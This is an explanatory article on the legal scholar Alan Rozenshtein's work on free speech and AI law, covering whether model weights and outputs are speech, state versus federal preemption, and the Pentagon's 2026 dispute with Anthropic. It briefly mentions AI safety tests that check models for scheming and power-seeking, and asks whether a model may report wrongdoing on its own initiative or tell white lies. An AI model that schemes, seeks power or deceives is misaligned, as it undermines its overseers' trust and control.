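# Alan Rozenshtein on constitutional law, open models and AI safety regulation

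## Who is Alan Rozenshtein, and which legal ideas does he work with?

Alan Z. Rozenshtein is an American legal scholar who writes about free speech, presidential power and the regulation of technology, in recent years mostly artificial intelligence (AI). He earned a history degree from Harvard in 2007 and a law degree there in 2013, then clerked for a federal appeals judge, J. Harvie Wilkinson III. From October 2014 to April 2017 he worked on cybersecurity and foreign intelligence as a lawyer in the National Security Division of the US Department of Justice. He joined the University of Minnesota Law School in 2017 and received tenure in 2024, according to his faculty page, *Alan Rozenshtein*. His early articles there dealt with surveillance, encryption and the tracking of disease. By October 2024, he was teaching a course on AI and the law and had organized a conference on liability for AI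 harm, according to his curriculum vitae (Rozenshtein, 2024).

He also became research director and a senior editor of *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security. In the summer of 2025, Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law launched *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI policy hosted by Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier of the Texas school. According to the R Street Institute, the first episode covered the Senate's rejection of a moratorium on state and local AI rules. According to the University of Minnesota, a grant paid for Rozenshtein's time as a fellow and adviser at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, from August 2025 to January 2026.

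He now works at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In early December 2026, Lawfare's *Alan Z. Rozenshtein* listed him as a member of technical staff at the company and an associate professor of law, on leave, at Minnesota. LawAI's *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein* adds that he is a senior research affiliate there and a contributing editor at *Lawfare*. "Member of technical staff" is a broad title in the AI industry and doesn't show what he works on. Brookings, the Washington think tank where he was a nonresident fellow, still listed his older roles in August 2026, and his Minnesota page does not mention Anthropic.

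The biographies date the move only roughly, to late spring 2026. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, which O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) published on May 1, listed his academic titles, but Lawfare listed his new title by June 3. He may have started earlier, since biographies often trail a new job by some weeks.

The timing matters because he had spent the preceding months commenting on Anthropic. In January, on *Scaling Laws*, Kraus, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) discussed the "constitution" that the company had just published for Claude, a long statement of the principles it wants the model to follow. Rozenshtein also wrote a *Lawfare* essay on the document, "The Moral Education of an Alien Mind". On February 27 he was the guest on the *Scaling Laws* episode *The Pentagon Goes to War With Anthropic* (2026), about the company's dispute with the Defense Department, and in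 March reporters from Reuters and Rolling Stone interviewed him about it. All of this appeared under his academic titles. The biographies do not show when he and Anthropic first discussed a job, so readers cannot tell whether a job was already a possibility when he made these comments.

He seems to have stepped back from hosting the podcast *Scaling Laws*. He still took part on June 19, in a debate with two economists about what AI should be for (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2026, *Justified Posteriors join Scaling Laws*). From about mid-September, the episode notes list Frazier but not Rozenshtein, including for a conversation about Anthropic's plan to go public. Frazier was again the only host on December 1, when Drew (2026) talked about reporting on AI on *Scaling Laws*.

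### Speech, conduct and the tests courts apply

Most of Rozenshtein's work on AI law starts from the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars government from abridging freedom of speech. It restricts only government, so a social media company doesn't violate it by deleting a post. Companies also have First Amendment rights, and a state that orders the company to restore the post may well violate them. For the same reason, a law about a commercial product can end up in court as a free speech dispute.

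Government has wide freedom to regulate conduct and much less to regulate speech, but the line between them is hard to draw because people also express themselves through conduct. Two Supreme Court cases about burning something in protest came out differently because of what the government was trying to protect. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, because the government wanted the cards intact so that the draft would run smoothly, whatever anyone meant by destroying one. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court threw out the conviction of a protester who had burned an American flag, because Texas had punished him for his message.

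The intermediate scrutiny test comes from *O'Brien* and applies to laws that limit speech only as a side effect of some other aim. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden no more speech than necessary. A law that singles out speech for its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Most laws fail that test. An ordinary economic regulation that doesn't touch speech needs only a rational basis, and nearly all pass.

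The choice of test therefore often decides the case. A court would probably treat a law requiring AI developers to protect their computers against theft as a regulation of conduct, but no court would uphold a law forbidding chatbots to criticize the governor. Proposed AI laws tend to fall between these examples, with a safety purpose and some effect on what a model can produce or who can obtain it.

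A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech before it happens, such as a requirement to get permission to publish. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment after publication. A censor can keep a story from ever reaching readers, while a newspaper that loses a libel case has already published its story. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would harm national security. If releasing an AI model counts as speech, a law requiring developers to get a license first would look much like a prior restraint. If it doesn't, the license would be closer to the approval a drug company needs for a new medicine.

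### Weights, source code, liability and preemption

Whether an AI model counts as speech depends partly on what it consists of. Source code is text that programmers write and that other programmers can read, learn from and argue about, which gives it a fair claim to be a form of communication between people. Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a trained model uses to turn an input into an output. A training program, not a person, sets them by repeatedly adjusting each number a little until the model's outputs improve. A person who opened a file of weights could learn almost nothing by reading it.

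The code needed to run a large model may be fairly short and ordinary, and most of what the model can do comes from its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, which can remove the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies. The release of weights is therefore the last point at which a rule aimed at the developer can have much effect, and a rule that applies at that point is the kind most likely to look like a prior restraint. Rozenshtein has since written an article on whether the First Amendment protects weights.

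Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A regulator sets rules in advance, whereas a liability suit comes after an injury, but the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, proof that the product or activity caused the harm may be enough, even if the company was careful. AI complicates both kinds of case because several parties may have contributed to the harm: the developer who trained the model, a second company that modified it, a third that built an app on it, and the user.

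Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can pass a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts also find preemption when a company could not obey both laws, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. If Congress has passed no law on a subject, there is usually nothing for a state law to conflict with. A company can challenge a state AI law by arguing that it abridges speech, that federal law preempts it, or both. A ruling that the law abridges speech would also restrict what Congress can do, because the First Amendment limits federal and state governments alike.

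### Technology companies and the First Amendment

Before he wrote much about AI, Rozenshtein wrote about companies that use free speech claims to escape regulation. *Silicon Valley's Speech* (2021) is subtitled "Technology Giants and the Deregulatory First Amendment". The term "Deregulatory First Amendment" refers to a wider development in American law. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescribing habits for drug marketing. The Court treated the law as a restriction on speech, although Vermont considered it a privacy rule for a commercial product. Critics of such rulings compare them to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court used another part of the Constitution to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours.

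Technology companies can argue more easily than most that a regulation restricts their speech. A steel mill can seldom say this of a safety rule, but a search engine or social network mostly collects, ranks and passes on information, so its lawyers can present many rules about its business as rules about what it says. If courts accept every such claim, legislatures can do little to regulate the industry, but if courts reject them all, a government could suppress an opinion it dislikes by regulating the companies that carry it.

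Rozenshtein returned to the problem in *Beyond the Editorial Analogy*, written with Kyle Langvardt, also a law professor. The paper criticizes the comparison between social media companies and newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticized, because choosing what to print is the editor's own speech. Under this analogy, a platform that removes or ranks posts is also exercising editorial judgment, which a state may not override.

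The analogy between platforms and newspapers makes sense because both choose what to show people, but it is loose. Newspaper editors read what they print and answer in court for libel, while a platform carries huge numbers of posts that no employee has read, and a federal statute, Section 230, shields it from most lawsuits over them. The rival analogy to telephone companies, which must carry every call, fits no better because they do not rank conversations or remove offensive ones.

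Langvardt and Rozenshtein used the title twice. They first used it for a short piece in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in December 2023, while the Supreme Court had two cases on the question before it. The full article followed in 2025, after the ruling. In February 2024, they also published a commentary titled "The Platforms Should Win the NetChoice Content Moderation Cases—but Narrowly". The companies' strongest supporters wanted more than a narrow win, which would stop a state from dictating what a platform must carry but wouldn't give the whole industry a defense against other rules, such as those on privacy or disclosure.

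The cases concerned two state laws from 2021. Florida's barred large platforms from banning political candidates, and Texas's barred them from removing posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association, challenged both laws, and two appeals courts reached opposite results. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, in July 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously sent both cases back to the lower courts. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, but the lower courts had looked mainly at feeds like Facebook's without asking how the laws would apply to other services, such as direct messages. Such a challenge succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

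Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion went further, to guide the lower courts. She wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. She relied on *Tornillo* and the cases that followed it. The judgment was narrow, but the reasoning favored the platforms and used the editorial analogy that Langvardt and Rozenshtein had wanted to move past in February 2024.

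*Moody* also left open a question that matters for AI. The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online and apply no standards of the platform's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets it decide which ones qualify. She doubted whether a human being would then be making the expressive choice that the First Amendment protects. That doubt is stronger for a chatbot, which writes its own sentences instead of sorting other people's.

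### What he expects from AI

Rozenshtein's clearest public statements about the dangers of AI concern the presidency. In November 2025 the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) announced a talk in which he would argue that AI is about to concentrate power in the executive branch to an unprecedented degree. In the lecture the talk was based on, which LawAI published that month, he said that this requires neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence, and that the capabilities involved were "doable with today's tools" or would be within a few years. He told Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, that he was thinking of AI in the next three to five years.

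He describes five routes. Fast-moving threats that involve AI lead presidents to rely more on emergency powers. Surveillance and law enforcement become cheap enough to automate, and propaganda becomes more persuasive. Secrecy in national security conceals AI systems that are already hard to understand. The fifth and least familiar route is that an AI model could apply the president's preferences to decisions at every level of government. Today a president depends on officials who may misread an instruction or quietly ignore it.

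O'Keefe and colleagues build on this in their May 2026 article. Civil servants sometimes refuse unlawful orders because they fear prosecution under a later president or object on grounds of conscience, and some take scandals to the press. An AI system built to obey and keep secrets would do neither, and it could act before a court had time to intervene. This concern about too much obedience differs from that of many writers on AI safety, who worry about systems that disobey the people in charge of them.

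The mechanism is easier to accept than the timetable. The three authors concede that government is slow to adopt software and that they do not know how fast or how deeply AI will change the executive branch. They do not oppose AI in public administration, and some of them would give it a large role. Their prediction also holds only if nobody acts to prevent it, and they ask whether engineers could build government AI to comply with court orders automatically or to report abuses to Congress. Vendors can also restrict how the government uses their AI. After Anthropic refused to allow full use of Claude, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk in early 2026, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by Rolling Stone and Reuters* (2026).

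## Does the First Amendment protect AI model weights and outputs?

In early 2024, the US Commerce Department asked the public about the risks and benefits of letting anyone download the weights of powerful AI models. It was also reportedly considering restrictions on exporting some AI systems. A coalition led by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, responded that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, citing court decisions that treated computer code as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that those decisions do not establish a general right to distribute weights.

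### What the courts said about source code

The best-known decision concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. Export rules then covered encryption, so Bernstein needed the State Department's permission to share the program. The department refused permission for both the source code and a paper describing the method. Bernstein sued, and a district court ruled that the paper and the source code were speech. It thought the same of object code, the ones and zeros a computer translates source code into before running it.

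In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it cared only about what the code did. The court replied that people write source code for other people to read as well as for machines. It did not rule on object code. The court then agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges and withdrew its opinion. The larger group never ruled, so the opinion has no legal force, though lawyers and judges still cite it.

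Two other appeals courts followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also about encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it chose intermediate scrutiny because the export rules targeted what the code could do. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment applied but upheld an order against distributing the program because the order restricted speech only as a side effect.

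Rozenshtein thinks the slogan "code is speech" is too broad. On his reading, *Bernstein* established only that something can be both code and speech, and a court still has to ask which aspect of the code the government is regulating.

### Why he thinks weights are different

Rozenshtein borrows an objection that the law professor Orin Kerr made to *Junger* more than twenty years earlier. The *Junger* court protected source code because it conveys ideas about programming, but Kerr pointed out that everything conveys ideas about itself. The best way to learn how a new padlock works is to take one apart, and the best way to learn how to rob a bank is to rob one. If conveying ideas in this way made something speech, the government could hardly regulate conduct at all.

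Rozenshtein therefore asks whether a piece of code serves mainly to communicate with people or to make a machine do something. He admits that the line between the two is not sharp, but he puts weights well on the machine side because their main purpose is to instruct a computer how to run the model, and people cannot use them to communicate with each other. He compares the source code of a toy model, which anyone who knows a little Python can follow, with an example of its weights, which even an expert could not understand.

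One might object that scientific data, such as the raw output of a seismograph, is just as unreadable, yet the First Amendment may well protect its publication. Weights are also, in a sense, a compressed version of the data a model was trained on. Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run a model, and seldom as a description of anything.

He granted two exceptions. Restricting weights might keep people from using a model at all, which could violate their rights, just as banning the sale of a video game would, even if the game's object code is not itself speech. He expected this exception to matter little, because most people used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude over the internet and didn't need the weights. Someone might also publish weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny, as it did against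 a man who burned his draft card.

Rozenshtein says he generally supports open models, and he was not looking for a way to restrict them. On a panel later that year, published as Ohm, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), *AI Regulation and Free Speech*, he described himself as more of an "AI accelerationist" than a safety person. He was skeptical of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, but he was frustrated when people said it would violate a right to publish weights. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at the Hoover Institution who takes a broad view of free speech, agreed with him about weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also agree in *Securing the Weights*, where they classify sharing weights as conduct.

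### Songs, video games and people who run their own models

Rozenshtein compares weights to object code, which he says courts have avoided treating as speech. CDT (2024), in a separate comment, reads *Corley* as holding the opposite. It quotes the Second Circuit's statement that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. That passage favors CDT. The fact that people cannot read weights doesn't settle the matter, because a digital recording of a song is also a list of numbers that nobody can read, and a government that banned the file would plainly be restricting music.

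CDT concedes that people cannot understand weights directly, but argues that they "read" them by running the model, which turns the weights into text and images they can use in their own work. Weights differ from a song file, though, which produces one recording that a musician made. They produce a different answer to each prompt, possibly one that nobody has thought of before. In this respect they are more like a piano than a recording, and a law about pianos is not usually a law about speech, although a ban on all pianos would affect music.

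The video game comparison has a similar limit. The Supreme Court protected games in 2011 because they communicate ideas, for example through dialogue. A game's designers supply most of those ideas, whereas someone who downloads model weights gets the means to produce text that does not yet exist. The comparison therefore supports a right to use models better than a right to publish them, and Rozenshtein uses it only to support the right to use them.

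Better tools for interpreting weights would weaken part of his argument. He already accepts that "sophisticated computational analysis" can reveal something about a model. If researchers could routinely tell from the weights what a model had learned, they might exchange weights as they now exchange data, and weights would no longer be useless for communication. His point about their main use would still hold as long as most people downloaded them to run the model, just as mailing a virus sample is not speech even though a biologist can learn a great deal from it.

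The exception for users is the part of his argument most vulnerable to change, because the more people run models themselves, the harder it is to say that a ban on weights hardly affects them. Open models were already widely downloaded when he wrote. CDT cites Meta's report that its Llama models had been downloaded more than 100 million times by December 2023, though the number of users may be much lower, since one company may download a model many times.

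Counting users is also an odd way to measure a right, since the right to read a book does not depend on how many others want it. A better test is whether the ban leaves people an adequate substitute. A cloud model will do for many purposes, but its owner may be able to see what users type, and can refuse their requests or withdraw the model. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to tell the post office they wanted communist propaganda from abroad before it would deliver any, even though they could still get the material by asking. That law singled out political ideas, which a ban on dangerous weights need not do, but the case still makes cloud access a weaker defense of a ban than Rozenshtein assumed.

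### The ruling on gun files

The closest recent ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing a working pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers, and the company sued. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against the company. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment covers some code, but not purely functional code with "no actual or intended expressive use".

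The company lost because its complaint did not describe its files well enough for the court to tell which kind they were. The files ranged from plain text about gun assembly to files ready for a printer. The company had declined the district court's offer to let it add the missing facts.

The ruling supports Rozenshtein's basic point that code is not automatically speech, but its test is easier to pass than his. He asks what weights are mainly for, while the Third Circuit's wording excludes only code that has no expressive use at all. A laboratory that released weights for other scientists to study might claim an intended expressive use, even if nearly everyone who downloaded them only wanted a free chatbot. The government would respond with Kerr's padlock, which people can also study. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) accordingly judged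 that the decision had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, even though the company in the case lost.

The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review it. They argue that the appeals courts now disagree about whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something but shows no further sign of expressiveness. If the justices took the case and ruled that it does, Rozenshtein's argument would have to rest on the claim that weights communicate nothing.

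### Are a model's answers speech?

Rozenshtein gives a different answer for outputs, the text and images a model produces. On the 2024 panel, Volokh argued that the First Amendment protects them whether or not a machine can be a speaker, because it also protects listeners. *Lamont* rested on Americans' right to receive their mail, not on whether foreign governments have free speech rights. People also ask chatbots for text they mean to publish themselves, which makes them speakers as well as listeners. The usual exceptions, such as libel, would still apply.

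Rozenshtein agreed that outputs are covered and predicted that judges would like this theory, since it spares them from deciding whether a model thinks or speaks. He was less sure how strong the protection should be. If a chatbot is a tool for making speech, like a typewriter, a court might apply only intermediate scrutiny. Volokh replied that the answer depends on the government's reason for the rule. A city may ban bullhorns at night because of the noise, but it may not tax typewriters that people use to write certain messages. In Volokh's view, nearly all rules about language models resemble the typewriter tax, because the government dislikes something the model might say.

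Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, asked whether this was true of mandatory safety audits. Volokh thought it was, since the audits test for harmful content. "Not always," Sharma answered, and events have strengthened her answer. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that safety tests also check for scheming and power-seeking, which they regard as conduct. Volokh himself said on the panel that when a program writes code and runs it with no human involved, that is action and the First Amendment has little bearing on it. An audit of what an AI agent does to other people's computers would therefore raise fewer First Amendment problems than an audit of what a chatbot says about elections.

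Peter Salib, another legal scholar, argues that model outputs are not protected. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) quotes his view that when a model emits text, "no one thereby communicates". The developer did not write the sentence and may never see it, and the user did not know what it would be. Salib also argued that safety rules must address outputs because nobody knows how to write a law that requires safe code. If each of those rules had to pass strict scrutiny, few would survive.

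This is a serious challenge to the listener theory, because a person had written the propaganda in *Lamont*. Mark and Scher give the example of a falling tree, whose crash does not become speech because a person hears it. They conclude that outputs are protected when a person uses a model to say something, and that the model has no rights of its own. That seems right for a user who asks for a draft of a letter to a newspaper, but it is less clear for one who asks a factual question and only reads the reply.

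*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, makes the fullest case for protecting outputs. Barthold argues that information has value to a reader whatever its source, and that the government cannot get around this by regulating the company instead of the reader. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court refused to hold a bookseller responsible for the content of every book in the shop, because the bookseller would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* to argue that developers are like editors, since they choose the training data and decide what the model should refuse to do. This second argument works better for answers the company deliberately shaped than for ones it did not expect.

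Barthold was responding to a 2025 ruling in Florida. A teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character, and his mother sued. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Conway refused, writing that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She relied on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about choices left to an AI. The case later settled, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case.

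McMullan and Frazier examine the documents that shape a model's answers, rather than the answers themselves. They argue that these documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, contain protected speech because identifiable people wrote them to state a company's values. The two companies disagree, for example, about whether a model may ever report wrongdoing on its own initiative or tell a white lie. Provisions that any careful business would adopt, such as caution about medical advice, are closer to a product's instructions and easier to regulate. The government could also require companies to publish the documents, or decline to buy models whose values it dislikes. The article appeared in *Lawfare*, and Frazier hosted a podcast with Rozenshtein, but it is not evidence of Rozenshtein's opinion.

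### A ban on dangerous weights

Suppose Congress makes it a crime to publish the weights of any model that, in government tests, gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. A company wants to release such a model.

Under Rozenshtein's test, publishing the weights is conduct, so the law needs only a rational basis and easily has one. This law still lets the company publish its research paper and human-readable source code. If the company can offer the model online with safeguards, users lose little. If the law also banned that, it would affect the users' own rights, and a court would have to examine the government's reasons more closely. An activist who posted the weights along with a manifesto could invoke the First Amendment but would probably lose, because Congress's purpose was to prevent an attack, not to suppress the manifesto.

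CDT would treat the weights as expressive, which would make a requirement to get a license before release a prior restraint. Mark and Scher think weights are probably unprotected, but they advise lawmakers to prepare for a court that disagrees. In that case, they expect a licensing system to survive if it has clear standards, quick decisions, access to a judge and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. They consider an outright ban riskier because the government might have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case and prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

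The company would add that the law is content-based, because the test measures what the model can tell people, and this would trigger strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher believe a rule about biological weapons could survive even strict scrutiny. They point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

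So a narrow ban backed by good test results might survive under either view. The choice matters more if Congress bans the weights of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That law would probably still pass Rozenshtein's test, since a crude threshold can be rational. CDT objects that computing power does not clearly correspond to any specific danger, and a court that regarded weights as speech could strike the law down for that reason alone.

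## Who should make the rules for frontier AI: states, Congress or the president?

California and New York have passed general safety laws for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but Congress has not. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

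Opponents of such laws have tried to get the federal government to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so the task force must base its lawsuits on a federal statute or a constitutional argument. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to "The strongest AI bills yet", an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

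In June 2024, while California's legislature was still considering SB 1047, Rozenshtein and the policy analyst Dean Ball published a *Lawfare* article titled "Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation". Kevin Frazier, Rozenshtein's podcast co-host, has argued that states should regulate how people use AI and Congress should regulate how companies develop it. A company trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training also affects customers in Texas, who cannot vote in California. The weakness of this argument is that Congress may not regulate development, and preemption would then leave nobody doing so.

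It is also unclear which state laws a preemption statute would displace. Many proposals spare "generally applicable" laws, but experts barely agree on what that means, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. It is safe to say only that such a law does not single out AI. SB 53 plainly singles out AI, while ordinary negligence law does not. A consumer protection law that a state has amended to mention chatbots would be a harder case.

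### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

A president can also try to control an AI company without a new law, by using powers that Congress granted for other purposes. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbade using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

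The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the meeting, distinguishes two powers in the Act's main section. One lets the government require a company to fill military orders first. Agencies use it regularly, and it was not at issue here. Under the other, the president can compel a company to accept a contract and can allocate its goods and services on conditions the president chooses. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so its limits are unclear.

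Rozenshtein argued that the answer depended on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the same model under different contract terms, the government could say it was asking for an existing product. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the product and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favored the government, though he agreed with Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, that neither side was certain to win.

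If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, the result would look much more like a new product, which the Act does not clearly let the government demand. Rozenshtein compared this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request, although the FBI was relying on a weaker statute than the Act. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a company's training decisions are editorial choices, a question Rozenshtein called unsettled. His view that publishing weights is conduct doesn't resolve it, because this question concerns what the company wants its model to refuse.

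He added that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior. It didn't.

### The supply chain risk designation

On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced a supply chain risk designation, which can bar a vendor from contracts on the grounds that it endangers national security systems. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Three days later, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation "political theater" and predicted courts would reject it.

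Two statutes allow such designations. Because Hegseth had acted immediately and apparently given no notice, Rozenshtein and Endrias, a law student, assumed he was using 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That statute requires the secretary to consult procurement officials, notify Congress, and find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. If the secretary keeps the reasons secret, he must justify that too.

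Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Endrias and Rozenshtein took this to mean covert hostile acts, such as hiding a backdoor in software. Anthropic's restrictions, by contrast, were in a contract that the Pentagon had signed the previous summer. Endrias and Rozenshtein also argued that Section 3252's procedure, which gives the target no notice and no chance to respond, makes sense for a foreign enemy but would raise serious constitutional problems for an American company.

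They found even less support for the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The statute lets the Pentagon exclude a vendor from its own contracts and from subcontracts on covered systems, but it doesn't let the Pentagon stop a contractor from using Claude for its private business or selling to Anthropic. Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors, provide the cloud computing Anthropic runs on, so the ban, taken literally, could have destroyed the company. On a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein called it essentially a sanctions regime. When the government wanted comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, it went to Congress for a law.

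Section 3252 appears to bar courts from reviewing a designation when the government withholds its reasons. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought Anthropic could overcome this bar because it does not protect actions that go beyond the statute, and because courts still hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly ruled them out. Hegseth would also have difficulty claiming that his reasons were secret after announcing them publicly.

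Endrias and Rozenshtein relied mainly on those public statements as evidence of pretext. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth also planned to keep using Claude for six more months, and earlier that week he had threatened to commandeer it as essential to national defense. The day after the designation, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract with what it described as similar limits. Endrias and Rozenshtein conceded that the comparison with OpenAI might be weak, since its limits may only repeat laws and policies that the government can change.

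They also conceded that the government had a real argument about reliability, because a vendor that can restrict how the military uses a product during an operation is a single point of failure, whatever its motives. Endrias and Rozenshtein answered that a buyer who dislikes a vendor's terms can go to a competitor, and that § 3252 was not written for such disagreements. Thayer (2026) later repeated the reliability argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda.

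### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had used both statutes. On March 3 Hegseth made formal determinations under § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It sued in California over the first and went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over the second. Rozenshtein filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case on March 13 and April 22, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The first brief came less than two weeks after his March article, and he has since joined Anthropic, so the article is best read with those ties in mind.

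In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a vendor's open position on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers had already told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

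Lin also found strong signs of pretext. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memo justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth had ordered it. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. In March he had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation, but Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running on national security systems. The government then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it the required notice. Anthropic lost only some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing and its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon remained free to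 choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit instead sided with the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued, giving more weight to the Pentagon's control over its AI suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. On September 25 it ruled against Anthropic 2–1. "The Department reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design," Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work.

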